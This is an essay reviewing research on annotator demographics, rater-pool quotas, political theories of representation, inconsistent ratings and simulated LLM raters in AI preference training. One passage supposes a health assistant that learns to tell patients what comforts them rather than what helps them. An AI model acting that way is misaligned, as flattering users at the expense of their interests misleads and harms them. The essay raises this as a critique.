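The early findings were mixed. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) introduced POPQUORN, a set of 45,000 judgements from 1,484 people whose sex, age and race matched the US population. The tasks included rating how offensive or polite a text was, and Pei and Jurgens reported effects of gender and age. DICES, another 2023 dataset, contains judgements on whether chatbot conversations were safe. In one part, more than 100 people rated the same 350 conversations, which makes it unusually good for studying disagreement.

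Also in 2023, Orlikowski and others published *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. The ecological fallacy is inferring something about an individual from the average of their group. If 60% of older raters find a post offensive, predicting "offensive" for every older rater will be wrong for 40% of them. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026), the researchers gave a prediction model separate components for each demographic group, such as each age band. This did no better than ignoring demographics or sorting raters into groups at random.

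Age, gender, race and education might predict ratings better in combination than any one of them does alone. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this on five datasets covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict how a particular person would answer. The input was the text alone in one version, the text and the rater's four attributes in another, and the text and an identification number for the rater in a third. They ran each version 30 times.

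The attributes helped a little when the raters in the test had also appeared in training, though the identification number helped much more. With new raters, the attributes made almost no difference. Orlikowski and colleagues explain this by showing that a rare combination of attributes works like a name. In the offensiveness data, 17 raters were white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree. A model can use his profile to link him to his other ratings without learning anything general about men like him. The gains came mostly from raters with such unique profiles, and the attributes did not make the ratings of people with common profiles easier to predict.

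Zhang and Çöltekin disagree. They combined six or more rater attributes, including political ideology and education, and designed a model that places raters who label posts alike near one another. On hate speech, their model reached an F1 score of 0.725, against 0.415 for a model given only the text. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the hateful posts and raises fewer false alarms.) Education and ideology were among the attributes most closely tied to raters' positions in the model.

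Their comparison changed two things at once, though, because the text-only model trained on majority verdicts and the other model on individual labels. When they replaced the component that reads the text with BERT or RoBERTa, the gain shrank to about 0.01 on hate speech but remained between 0.03 and 0.04 on toxic comments. Almost every rater in the hate-speech test had also appeared in training, so the model could again have used a detailed profile to identify an individual rater. The result for new raters in *Beyond Demographics* is the better guide for a recruiter, who has to decide whom to hire before seeing anyone's ratings. But the four attributes in that study did not include politics.

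Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, suggest why POPQUORN at first seemed to show more. Its offensiveness ratings came from only 262 people, who gave about 50 each. If a few of the older raters happen to be strict, their hundreds of strict ratings can look like evidence about older people in general. Maurer and colleagues therefore gave each rater a personal baseline in their analysis, which the original analysis had not done. No demographic characteristic then had a reliable effect on its own, either in POPQUORN or in a hate-speech dataset with 1,385 raters. Their method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so the true effects may be small rather than absent.

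Several narrower studies agree that the effects are modest and depend on what the raters have to judge:

- In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled the same comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Their politics affected how they classified the subject of a comment, but not whether they thought its writer had been vaccinated or regretted it.
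- In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), raters' politics had a detectable link with labelling election posts as conspiracy theories. Its strength was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose between courses of action in everyday situations, and their choices were similar across nationalities, age groups and genders.

### Small for individuals, larger for averages

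Demographic quotas can still be useful despite these findings, because a rater pool doesn't need to predict individuals. A quota has to get a group's average right, and groups can have quite different averages even when membership reveals little about any one person.

In a population with two equal halves, 60% of one half and 40% of the other might call a post offensive. The variance of the judgement would be 0.25, since the population as a whole splits evenly. Each group's average would be 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between groups would be 0.01, and group membership would explain only 4% of the variation. Two people from the same half would agree 52% of the time, and two people from different halves would agree 48% of the time. Even with a gap as large as 20 points between the groups, knowing which group a person belongs to helps little in guessing their answer.

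Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, calculated the share of variation that demographics explain in three datasets. The third, D3CODE, has raters from many countries. When two groups are the same size and answers to a question are evenly split, the gap between the groups is the square root of the share explained, so these figures can be converted into the gaps used in the quota test.

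| Dataset | Most variation that any one characteristic explains | Gap between two equal groups that would produce it | Error if the pool is 60:40 and the population 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1.7% | 13 points | 1.3 points |
| POPQUORN | 2.6% | 16 points | 1.6 points |
| D3CODE | 6.2% | 25 points | 2.5 points |

These gaps are rough estimates, because real characteristics often have more than two categories and the gap varies from post to post. They are also upper limits, since Wang and colleagues report only the maximum for each dataset. Wang and colleagues also found that pairs of raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups, which corresponds to a similar typical gap of about 18 points.

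A fairly lopsided pool would therefore be off by one to three points, which is about the same as the sampling error of a random pool of 1,000. An error of that size could reverse the majority on a question that divides people 51 to 49, but would hardly matter on one that divides them 70 to 30.

Wang and colleagues explain statistically why demographic effects show up in averages. Each judgement consists of what most people think of the text, a shift associated with the rater's demographics, and a personal remainder. Averaging the judgements of $n$ raters reduces the variance of the personal remainder to $\sigma^2/n$ but leaves the demographic shift. In their tests, giving language models the raters' profiles barely changed accuracy in predicting individual judgements (from 58.7% to 58.8% with the better method), but the correlation between the models' predictions and the average judgement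 of all raters rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

But the same numbers imply a limit to what quotas can achieve. If the most informative characteristic explains 6% of the variation, the other 94% is among people who share that characteristic, and a quota on it doesn't control which of them volunteer. Two pools can therefore match a population on the same characteristics and still contain people who judge differently. Maurer and colleagues encountered this problem when they divided the 4,309 raters in D3CODE into two random halves with similar demographics. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both halves.

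### Content about the rater's own group

Demographics appear to matter most when content is about the rater's own group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work that found the clearest differences in cases such as LGBTQ raters judging homophobic content. In D3CODE, Maurer and colleagues found signs that women react more strongly than men to posts containing slurs related to prostitution. They also cite a study in which conservative raters found anti-Black statements less toxic, and posts in African American English more toxic, than other raters did.

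An average over a whole dataset can hide such a difference. If a group differs from everyone else by 40 points on posts about itself and not at all on other posts, and one post in twenty is about the group, the average gap is two points. A developer who looked only at the average would drop the quota and miss the posts that the group judges differently. Most dataset developers also assign posts to raters at random, so few of the posts about a group reach its members. Non-binary raters supplied 64 of the 10,359 labels in Zhang and Çöltekin's hate-speech test.

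Maurer and colleagues recommend sending certain items to the people they concern, for instance having many women of different backgrounds judge posts with slurs against women. This differs from balancing the whole pool. If a group is 5% of the population and its ratings differ from everyone else's by 40 points, including it at its proportional share moves the pool's average by only two points compared with leaving it out. A proportional quota therefore lets the developer hear from the group but hardly changes the result, even on the posts its members know most about.

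### Political views and moral values as strata

If demographics are mostly a rough guide to people's views, a recruiter could try to balance the pool on those views directly. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a language model some of each rater's ratings and had it write a short description of the values behind them. A second language model used this "value profile" to predict the rater's other ratings. They then compared how well it did with how well a model did when given the rater's demographics.

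Demographics added little for hate speech or for the chatbot conversations in DICES. Demographics as a whole did better than the value profiles on OpinionQA, a set of survey questions about American public affairs, where political affiliation was highly predictive. The profiles were more informative on the other datasets that recorded demographics, though the results for two small datasets, including PRISM, were noisy.

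Sorensen and colleagues also sorted the raters into clusters with similar profiles. In OpinionQA, one cluster was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal, although the method used no data on the raters' politics. In DICES, the clusters cut across every demographic group and separated people with a high tolerance for offensive language from people more sensitive to possible harm. Just two clusters preserved 60% of the useful information in the raters' own past answers. A DICES pool that met every demographic quota could therefore still contain far too many or too few people who are sensitive to possible harm.

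Whether a chatbot should argue for more fossil fuels is much more like a question in an opinion survey than a judgement about whether a comment is rude. The weak effects in studies of offensive language therefore probably understate how much a pool's political balance matters on the questions that lead people to accuse designers of imposing their values. HUMAINE's finding that politics matters less than age is only weak evidence against this, because few of its conversations seem to have been political.

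Some independent evidence also supports balancing on moral values. Of the characteristics Maurer and colleagues examined in D3CODE, only "care", a questionnaire measure of how much a person values protecting the vulnerable, had a reliable effect of its own in both halves. In *Whose Values?* (2025), raters judged which of 19 values a social media post expressed. For eight of these values, how strongly a rater held the value helped predict whether she saw it in the post.

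Values are still hard to use as quotas. A recruiter needs to know how common each value is in the target population, and censuses don't measure values such as tolerance of offensive language. A good survey could provide an estimate, though with some error. Sorensen's profiles are also based on people's past ratings, so a recruiter would need to run a trial round before filling any places. Finally, online workers who learn that places for traditionalists are still open have a reason to describe themselves as traditionalists even if they aren't.

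Balancing the pool on raters' opinions also risks circularity. If a developer requires half the pool to favour assisted dying, the raters will split evenly on that question, and the result will only reflect the developer's choice. Strata based on broad values, such as care or loyalty, reduce this problem but do not remove it, because somebody still has to decide which values to list and where to divide high from low.

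Political affiliation is a reasonable compromise. Surveys and election results provide benchmarks for it, people are used to being asked about it, and HUMAINE shows that a recruiter can fill political strata. But among the raters in *PluriHarms* (2026), who judged the harmfulness of prompts to AI systems, conservatism had a correlation of only 0.45 with the importance of religion. Politics therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in religiosity, and a politically balanced pool could still be much too secular.

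Sorensen and colleagues also argue that it may be fairer to represent people by values they would endorse on reflection than by demographics, because people have at least some choice over their values but don't choose where they are born or how old they are. They still recommend collecting demographic data to check whether a system serves some groups worse than others. A developer can do this without setting demographic quotas for the pool.

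### The number of possible combinations

Balancing the pool on every plausible characteristic would require a very large pool. Two genders, three age bands, four ethnicities, four levels of education and three political leanings make 2 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 288 combinations, or cells. A pool of 1,500 people would have about five raters per cell, and on an evenly split question, the average judgement of five people has a typical error of 22 percentage points. The developer would need 14,400 raters to have 50 in every cell.

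In practice the cells are far from equal in size. Suppose that women are half of a population, people over 55 are 35%, members of one ethnic minority are 6%, people with postgraduate degrees are 12% and political independents are 30%. If these characteristics are unrelated, about one person in 2,600 has all five, and a representative pool of 1,500 will more often than not include nobody who does. Adding religion, with five categories, would raise the number of cells to 1,440.

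Recruiters therefore usually set quotas on each characteristic separately. The five characteristics have only 16 categories in total, which a pool of 1,500 can easily fill. Separate quotas are sufficient if the effects of the characteristics add up. For example, if being older raises a person's chance of approving an answer by 10 points whatever their politics, and being conservative lowers it by 5 points whatever their age, the pool's average depends only on how many older people and how many conservatives it contains, not on how many people are both.

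The effect of one rater characteristic can depend on another. In the hate-speech dataset that Maurer and colleagues analysed, older conservatives tended to give lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Neither age nor ideology had a reliable effect on its own.

| Group | Share of population | Share of pool | Would call the post hateful |
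|---|---|---|---|
| Younger liberals | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Younger conservatives | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Older liberals | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Older conservatives | 25% | 10% | 40% |

The pool is half younger and half older, and half liberal and half conservative, so it meets every quota. In the population, 50% would call the post hateful, but in the pool 56% would. A developer who checked age and politics separately in the population would find no gap by either and conclude that neither needed a quota. PRISM's census matching also overlooked combinations of characteristics. HUMAINE's analysis does too, because it adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics and has no term for combinations of them.

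One way to deal with small cells is to cross only the characteristics that seem to interact. Three age bands and three political leanings make nine cells, with an average of about 167 people in each from a pool of 1,500. Another is to estimate results for the small cells with a statistical model that also uses data from similar cells. The estimate for older Asian independents would then come mostly from other older people, other Asian people and other independents, so it would be least reliable if older Asian independents' views differed from what those groups' views would suggest.

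### The cost of leaving one out

Recruiters who cannot balance a pool on every characteristic risk skewing the results by leaving out one that matters, as many American state pollsters did in 2016. Polls in several Midwestern states showed Hillary Clinton ahead of Donald Trump, but Trump won those states. Many state polls had adjusted their samples for characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity, but not for education. Graduates were more willing than other people to answer polls, and in that election they were also considerably more likely to support Clinton.

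Suppose, with invented figures, that graduates are 40% of a state's voters and that 55% of them support Clinton, compared with 44% of everyone else. Her true support is 48.4%. If 55% of the people who answer the poll are graduates, her support in the poll will be just above 50%. The error is the 11-point gap in support times the 15-point excess of graduates, or about 1.7 points, which is enough to make the wrong candidate appear to be ahead. Education explained only part of the polling error in 2016, since many voters also decided late and favoured Trump.

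The pollsters' omission had done much less harm four years earlier, when graduates and non-graduates voted more alike. With a gap of one point between the two groups, the same excess of graduates would have produced an error of 0.15 points. The gap had since grown, so the polls could fail without the samples getting worse.

Developers who use rater pools face this problem more often than pollsters do, because each new topic can divide raters by a different characteristic. A developer might reasonably conclude from ratings of recipes and health advice that education needs no quota, then use the same pool for questions about immigration, on which graduates and non-graduates may disagree sharply. Such an imbalance is plausible, since graduates were a majority in PRISM. To detect it, the developer would have to record characteristics it set no quotas for and check whether judgements on each topic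 differ by those characteristics.

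## Whether resembling a group is enough to represent it

If a developer solved these sampling problems and recruited a pool that matched its target population on every characteristic that affects people's judgements, the pool would closely resemble that population. Whether it would also represent the population depends on what it means to represent someone, which political theorists have long debated.

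### Standing for and acting for

Most later writers use a distinction that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin drew in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* follows her in defining "to represent" as to "make present again". Pitkin called representation descriptive when it works by resemblance, as when a map represents a country. Representation is substantive when the representative acts in the interest of the people represented and in a way that responds to them. A lawyer can represent a client in court this way without resembling her.

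English uses "represent" both for depicting something and for acting on someone's behalf. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* points out that German has separate verbs, *darstellen* for what a picture does and *vertreten* for what a lawyer or politician does. The phrase "representative sample" uses the first sense. An advocate of demographic matching who moves from "this pool is representative" to "this pool represents you" has switched to the second sense and needs an argument for doing so.

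Pitkin doubted that resembling someone was enough to act for them. A portrait can be accurate, but it doesn't decide anything. The political theorist Iris Marion Young made the same point in a 1997 passage quoted in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (Mansbridge, 1999), where she wrote that similarity to constituents "says nothing about what the representative does".

Some evidence from legislatures suggests that resembling a group is not enough to represent it. In the 1970s New Hampshire had more women legislators than any other state, but the political scientist Irene Diamond found that most of them did not see themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year and attracted many older homemakers who did not want a political career. Carol Swain, who studied Black members of Congress, concluded in 1993 that electing more Black members would not necessarily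 advance Black Americans' tangible interests.

### The case for resemblance

The best-known defences of descriptive representation do not claim that resemblance guarantees good representation. Anne Phillips argued in *The Politics of Presence* (1995) that parties offer voters packages of policies, so concerns that fit no package tend to be left out. Members of a neglected group can raise these concerns when they are present for decisions, and can suggest options that no party has thought of. She also argued that disadvantaged groups need more vigorous advocates than they usually get, and that these groups' presence has symbolic value.

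Although Young had doubts about similarity, she thought members of a group might share a social perspective, meaning what they tend to notice and ask about because of their position in society. *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) distinguishes this perspective from their interests and opinions. A shared perspective gives people similar starting points for a discussion, but not the same conclusions. For example, two wheelchair users may both notice that a chatbot's travel advice ignores stairs and still disagree about assisted dying.

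When raters in a pool rank four answers, they record their conclusions but not the questions and reasons that led to them. If Young is right, the usual rating task therefore collects the part of a rater's thinking that she is least likely to have in common with her group.

Mansbridge thinks groups should have representatives who resemble them in some circumstances. She distinguishes deliberation, in which members of a democratic assembly try to work out which policies are good and for whom, from aggregation, in which they settle conflicts of interest by counting votes. She argues that deliberation needs resemblance far more than aggregation does.

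Her example is left-handed people. A right-handed legislator who will lose the next election by ignoring left-handers has enough reason to vote in their interest. But a discussion about the design of surgical instruments would probably go better with a left-hander taking part, who knows things that others would have to be told and can respond when the discussion takes an unexpected turn.

Mansbridge gives several practical reasons for including more than one informed member of a group in a discussion. Members develop ideas together, they may hesitate to speak when they are few, and they need to be present on many committees. Above all, they disagree among themselves. She thinks Congress represented African Americans better with both William Gray and George Crockett than it would have with only one of them. Gray declined to support the Black caucus's alternative budget, while Crockett criticised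 the State Department for refusing Yasser Arafat a visa.

Raters normally work alone, and the developer adds up their choices. A rater pool therefore does only one part of an assembly's work, aggregating preferences, and Mansbridge thinks resemblance matters least for that part. Of her reasons for representing a group in proportion to its size, only disagreement within the group clearly applies to people who never talk to each other.

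But she thinks aggregation can do without resemblance because voters can punish a legislator who neglects them. Nobody can vote out a rater, so a right-handed rater loses nothing by preferring an answer that is useless to left-handers. Resemblance may be the only thing that connects a rater's choices to anyone else's interests. It is therefore more necessary in a rater pool than in a legislature, though it doesn't follow that it is enough.

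### Mansbridge's four contexts and the rater's task

Mansbridge identifies four contexts in which the benefits of descriptive representation are most likely to outweigh its drawbacks. One is distrust between groups. People who have long been subordinate may not speak openly to a representative from the group that dominated them, and the representative may not listen well. In the early 1970s, US Senator Birch Bayh suggested that supporters of the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional ban on sex discrimination, model its wording on an existing amendment. They distrusted him and refused. Their amendment failed, and Mansbridge thinks a powerful woman senator might have persuaded them to accept wording that would have saved it.

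A rater never meets the people she resembles, so she has no conversations with them that the resemblance could improve. She may still understand their writing better than an outsider would, which would fit the finding that demographics matter most when raters judge content about their own group. For instance, a pool that includes speakers of African American English may be less likely to mistake ordinary remarks in that dialect for rude ones.

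The next context is uncrystallised interests, where an issue is so new that parties and candidates have not taken positions on it. In 1993 Carol Moseley-Braun was the only Black member of the US Senate when another senator proposed renewing a design patent that featured the Confederate flag. The issue had played no part in her election. She saw why it mattered, argued against the renewal and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes to defeat it.

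Questions about chatbots are often new in this way. Few people have a settled view on whether a chatbot should imitate a widow's dead husband at her request, and no political party has a policy on it. Of the four contexts, uncrystallised interests therefore gives the strongest case for recruiting varied raters. But Moseley-Braun could object to the proposal itself and explain why, whereas a rater who sees two imitations of the husband can only say which is better. Raters for the PRISM dataset could at least introduce a subject, because they wrote their own opening messages.

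In the remaining two contexts, the benefits come from people seeing members of their group in power. Where a society has treated a group as unfit to govern, members who hold office show that the group can govern. Where a government has excluded a group, their presence can make the government more legitimate in the group's eyes. Raters are anonymous pieceworkers, so their work does little to show that their group can govern. But a developer could publish the makeup of its pool, and some users might trust the model more as a result.

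That trust could be misplaced. Mansbridge warns that voters may assume a representative who resembles them is serving them, and stop checking. One Black member of Congress told Swain that his voters' loyalty left him with almost no one watching his performance. Chatbot users would find checking even harder because they cannot look up how "their" raters voted. In *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited*, Mansbridge (2023) also accepted evidence that Black constituents feel better represented by Black legislators but do not trust the wider political system more.

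### How a rater differs from a legislator

Pitkin's scheme also includes formalistic representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this concerns how representatives get their position and how others hold them to account. Raters differ from legislators in these respects and in what they can do.

| | Elected legislator | Paid rater |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Voters choose her and can remove her | The developer or its contractor hires her and can drop her |
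| Agenda | She can propose laws and amendments | She chooses among candidate responses, sometimes after writing the prompt |
| Deliberation | She argues with colleagues and hears their reasons | She usually judges alone and gives no reasons |
| Constituents | She knows who they are, and they can contact her | Nobody has told her that she stands for anyone |
| Chance to revise | She can amend a law after seeing its effects | She rarely sees the trained model or gets to change her ratings |

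Real legislators do not always meet the standard in the middle column. Before the Illinois legislature voted on the Equal Rights Amendment, Mansbridge asked several members how they knew what their constituents thought. One from a rural district said his constituents felt as he did, because they had the same upbringing and had done the same work. She calls this introspective representation, in which the legislator consults his own views and assumes they match his voters'. A rater who clicks on the answer she likes best does much the same thing, though probably without thinking of anyone else.

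Mansbridge accepts that introspective representation can be democratic even if the legislator never speaks to constituents after the election. Her *Rethinking Representation* (2003) argues more generally that forms of representation that fail the usual tests of accountability have their own standards. So a critic can't dismiss raters just because they have no contact with the people they resemble.

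In the introspective case, though, voters control the outcome by choosing the representative. Mansbridge says the selection must therefore involve open and accurate communication that helps voters understand their own interests. A rater pool doesn't meet this condition for accepting introspection in a legislator, because the developer sets the quotas, a recruitment platform fills them, and the people the raters resemble never see the candidates.

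An advocate could answer that the arrangement as a whole might represent people even if no single rater does. *Political Representation*, an article in the journal *Raisons politiques*, describes representation as a feature of a system, not of an individual. But it also defines representation as acting in people's interest in a manner responsive to their wishes, so the system would need a way to detect a group's objections and act on them. In Mansbridge's later ideal of "recursive representation", for example, representatives and constituents stay in contact and influence each other. Demographic quotas don't provide this, but a developer could imitate it by showing the trained model to members of each group and letting them dispute its answers.

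### From shared characteristics to shared judgements

The inference from a pool's resemblance to a model that acts for a group can be set out in four steps:

1. The raters share the group's characteristics.
2. People who share those characteristics judge alike.
3. The choice that a rater records expresses her judgement.
4. A model trained on those choices serves the group.

A recruitment form records categories, while the arguments for descriptive representation depend on experience, which is a problem for the claim about shared characteristics. Mansbridge counts a former farmer as a descriptive representative of farmers because he has lived as they do. Conversely, some African Americans did not regard General Colin Powell, whose family came from the West Indies, as someone who would act like them in office. Voters notice a politician's accent, manner and history as well as his category.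 The Illinois legislator, too, relied on a cluster of similarities between himself and his district.

A developer can reply that it could ask potential raters about relevant experience. It could recruit people who have claimed disability benefits to judge answers about those benefits, instead of relying on a mix of ages and ethnicities to include some. This is a good reply where the relevant experience is obvious, but for a general-purpose chatbot it often isn't. Mansbridge (2023) agrees with other scholars that which experiences matter depends on the issue and the setting.

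The claim that similar people judge alike is open to the charge of essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share an essential nature that outsiders lack. Mansbridge considers essentialism the greatest drawback of choosing representatives by group. It tends to hide disagreement within the group and to present the views of its more powerful members as those of the whole group. She notes that feminist organisations which appealed to sisterhood mostly described the concerns of white middle-class women. A developer that hires six Muslim raters and labels their average rating "the Muslim view" makes the same mistake, particularly if all six are young graduates.

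But a representative pool doesn't need every member of a group to agree. A large enough pool can include a group's disagreements, and group averages can differ even though demographics only weakly predict individual ratings. The developer can also report how many members of a group chose each answer, without attributing a single view to the group. I think this is enough to answer the objection that counting people by group is essentialist, though it doesn't show that any particular rater speaks for her group.

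### Whether a recorded choice is a preference

Even if a group's members would judge alike after some thought, their ratings may not reflect those judgements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not express a preference. They start from survey research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave answers that looked almost random when asked the same political question months apart. He concluded that they had answered without having an attitude to measure. Later psychologists showed that people also construct preferences on the spot, so they choose differently when the same risk is described as a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate.

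Raters can also mean different things by the same word. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Even if both answered consistently, their disagreement would not show that they want different things from a chatbot.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such problems in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs in which one rater had scored similar material twice, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The prompts were identical in 135 of these 136 pairs, but only 65 also had identical answers, so many of the raters may have just preferred one answer to the other. Restricting the search to the same prompt, answer and model left 44 cases.

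One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases, including the greeting, as non-attitudes, where the material gave no plausible basis for a preference. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, including the answer about West, because a reader could see it as either balanced or evasive. These classifications depend on the researchers' judgement. A short reply such as "You're welcome" may also deserve different scores in different conversations.

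In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Some prompts came in pairs that made the same request in different words. When the same person rated both prompts in a pair, the two scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But there were only three pairs, and the rate ranged from 5% to 24% among them.

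Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. This finding has the most serious implications for training, but the filter used a different measure of inconsistency from the comparisons above.

Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater, they then divided the variance of her ratings within a theme by the variance expected from random sets of her ratings:

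$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{Var}(\text{rater } a\text{'s ratings in theme } t)}{\text{expected variance of random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

A value near 1 means a rater's scores varied about as much within one theme as across prompts picked at random. But prompts on the same theme can differ in severity. A rater who gives 20 to a story about teasing a cat and 95 to a request for graphic torture will count as less consistent than one who gives 90 to both, though she may be judging more carefully.

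The 13-point figure is the gap between two groups of raters. Those in the more consistent half gave harm scores that were on average 13.19 points higher than those in the less consistent half. If both halves supply the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by about half the gap, or 6.6 points. The gap may exist simply because people who condemn everything on a theme will look both strict and consistent.

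To determine the majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and classed it as harmful or not, using 50 as the cutoff. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters instead of the whole pool, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Since keeping either half changed some verdicts, part of the effect probably comes from prompts with narrow majorities, whose verdicts might change under almost any split of the pool.

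Random answers partly cancel out, as a defender of RLHF can say, but they also dilute the differences that demographic quotas are meant to capture. If 30% of the raters in each of two groups have no opinion and click at random, and 70% of the remaining raters in one group and 50% in the other prefer answer A, the recorded shares are 64% and 50%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. Biases that push everyone the same way, such as a reaction to alarming words, don't cancel at all.

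Matching a pool's demographics would not solve the problem of inconsistent ratings, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, ethnicity and the other traits they examined predicted almost none of the variation in inconsistency. Showing raters some items twice is cheaper and more direct. They estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also accept that raters comparing two concrete answers often have a stable preference, especially when one answer is clearly better. Whether raters have stable preferences is most doubtful on unfamiliar moral questions, the ones that prompt the charge of imposed values.

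### Preferences in place of values

Even a stable preference between two answers is not the same as a value. In the fossil-fuel example, a rater might choose the balanced survey over the one-sided essay because she cares about fairness in public debate, or because she finds the essay badly written. Her click is the same in both cases, so a reward model trained on it has to score answers on other subjects without information about her reason.

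Researchers rarely address this difference. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what researchers mean by "values" in papers on aligning AI with human values. They started from four influential papers, including the one on InstructGPT, collected 576 that cited them between 2016 and 2024, and kept the 94 that discussed values more than in passing. At least two of the team read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

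They found that roughly 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a substitute for them, and 91% did not say which group of people's values they meant. Two readers agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values at all, with a kappa of only 0.22, and they did not resolve every disagreement. The sample ends in 2024 and favours heavily cited papers. Even so, the percentages are so large that the general pattern would probably hold despite considerable error.

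Smart and colleagues trace the habit of substituting preferences for values to economics, where a person's choices are taken to reveal what she wants. The substitution has some merit, because preferences are easy to collect and a developer who looked past people's choices to their "real" values would have to decide what those were. But ratings from a pool that exactly matched the population might still show only which answers people liked at a glance, and an advocate would need further evidence that the ratings reflect the population's values.

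### Whether the trained model serves the group

Even if the clicks do express what raters want, acting for a group in Pitkin's sense also means acting in its interests, which can differ from what its members like in the moment. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting instead of what helps them over time. Such a model could get excellent ratings from a perfectly matched pool of patients while giving them bad advice.

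A serious objection is that a developer who overrules patients' ratings for their own good is plainly imposing its values. This is why Pitkin's definition requires responsiveness as well as attention to interests. When a lawyer tells her client that the plea he prefers will send him to prison, he can hear her reasons, change his mind or dismiss her. Patients could have a similar safeguard if the developer told them how the advice turned out and asked them again. A single round of ratings doesn't give them that chance, however well stratified it is.

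### Simulated raters

If resembling a group were enough to represent it, a developer might not need human raters. It could instruct a language model to answer as a Black woman or a man with a college degree would, and collect as many ratings as it liked. Several papers in Smart and colleagues' audit already replace human raters with simulated ones, often because people are slow and expensive.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested how well such simulated raters resemble real ones. They took 43,402 human ratings of how intimate, offensive or polite various texts were, and had 23 open-weight models rate the same texts. Each model rated them both without demographic information and with profiles that named one or two characteristics of the imagined rater. The researchers compared the probability the model gave to each of the five possible answers with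 the answers of real people who fitted the profile.

Their score was

$$s = 1 - \frac{|P_1 - Q_1| + |P_2 - Q_2| + |P_3 - Q_3| + |P_4 - Q_4|}{4}$$

where $P_k$ is the total probability that the model gave to the lowest $k$ of the five answers, and $Q_k$ is the share of the group's real ratings that fell on those answers. The sum measures how far one would have to move probability along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect match scores 1. If a model is certain of an answer one step away from the answer that everyone in the group gave, it scores 0.75.

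Without any profile, the models came closest to the ratings of white and college-educated people. When given profiles, base models, which have had only pre-training, moved closer to the ratings of every group they were asked to imitate. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, moved closer to the ratings of white people, men, people with a college degree and people with at most a high-school education. They moved further from the ratings of Black people, Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees. Profiles did not help larger models more than smaller ones.

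Occhipinti and colleagues summarise this as a gain for majority groups and a loss for minorities. That summary fits the results for race and gender well, but not those for education. The loss was greatest on offensiveness, where a profile of a Black woman lowered the score of instruction-tuned models by 0.087. This equals moving about 35% of the probability one step further from the ratings that Black women gave.

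The profiles seem to have made the models exaggerate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average offensiveness ratings changed as follows.

| Group | How the group's real ratings differ from the overall average | How the profile shifted instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

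Women's real ratings hardly differed from the average, but models told to answer as a woman rated the texts as noticeably more offensive. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as a stereotype of the group replacing its actual judgements. On politeness, profiles often improved the match with human ratings, but mainly because the models had been underrating politeness for everyone and the profiles happened to raise their ratings.

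The study covers three tasks in English, none of which involves contested moral questions. Each text had only about six human ratings, so estimates of any one group's view of a text are rough, though the researchers checked their main comparisons with measures less sensitive to the small number of ratings. They advise against using demographic prompts as a substitute for recruiting people from the groups concerned.

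An advocate of human rater pools might say that these simulations fail because they resemble their groups badly, but better models could remove that defect. If resemblance is what matters, a model that reproduced exactly how a group's members would rate every answer would represent the group as well as a matched pool of human raters does, and at a fraction of the cost.

Many people would still object that no member of the group had taken part, and that the group couldn't correct the model if its members changed their minds. These objections are reasonable, but they are based on participation and responsiveness, not on resemblance. The second also applies to the usual human pool, whose raters answer to nobody in the group and seldom get to revise their ratings. Human raters do take part, but an advocate who relies on that has to explain how the participation of a few hundred people can count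 as the participation of the millions who resemble them.

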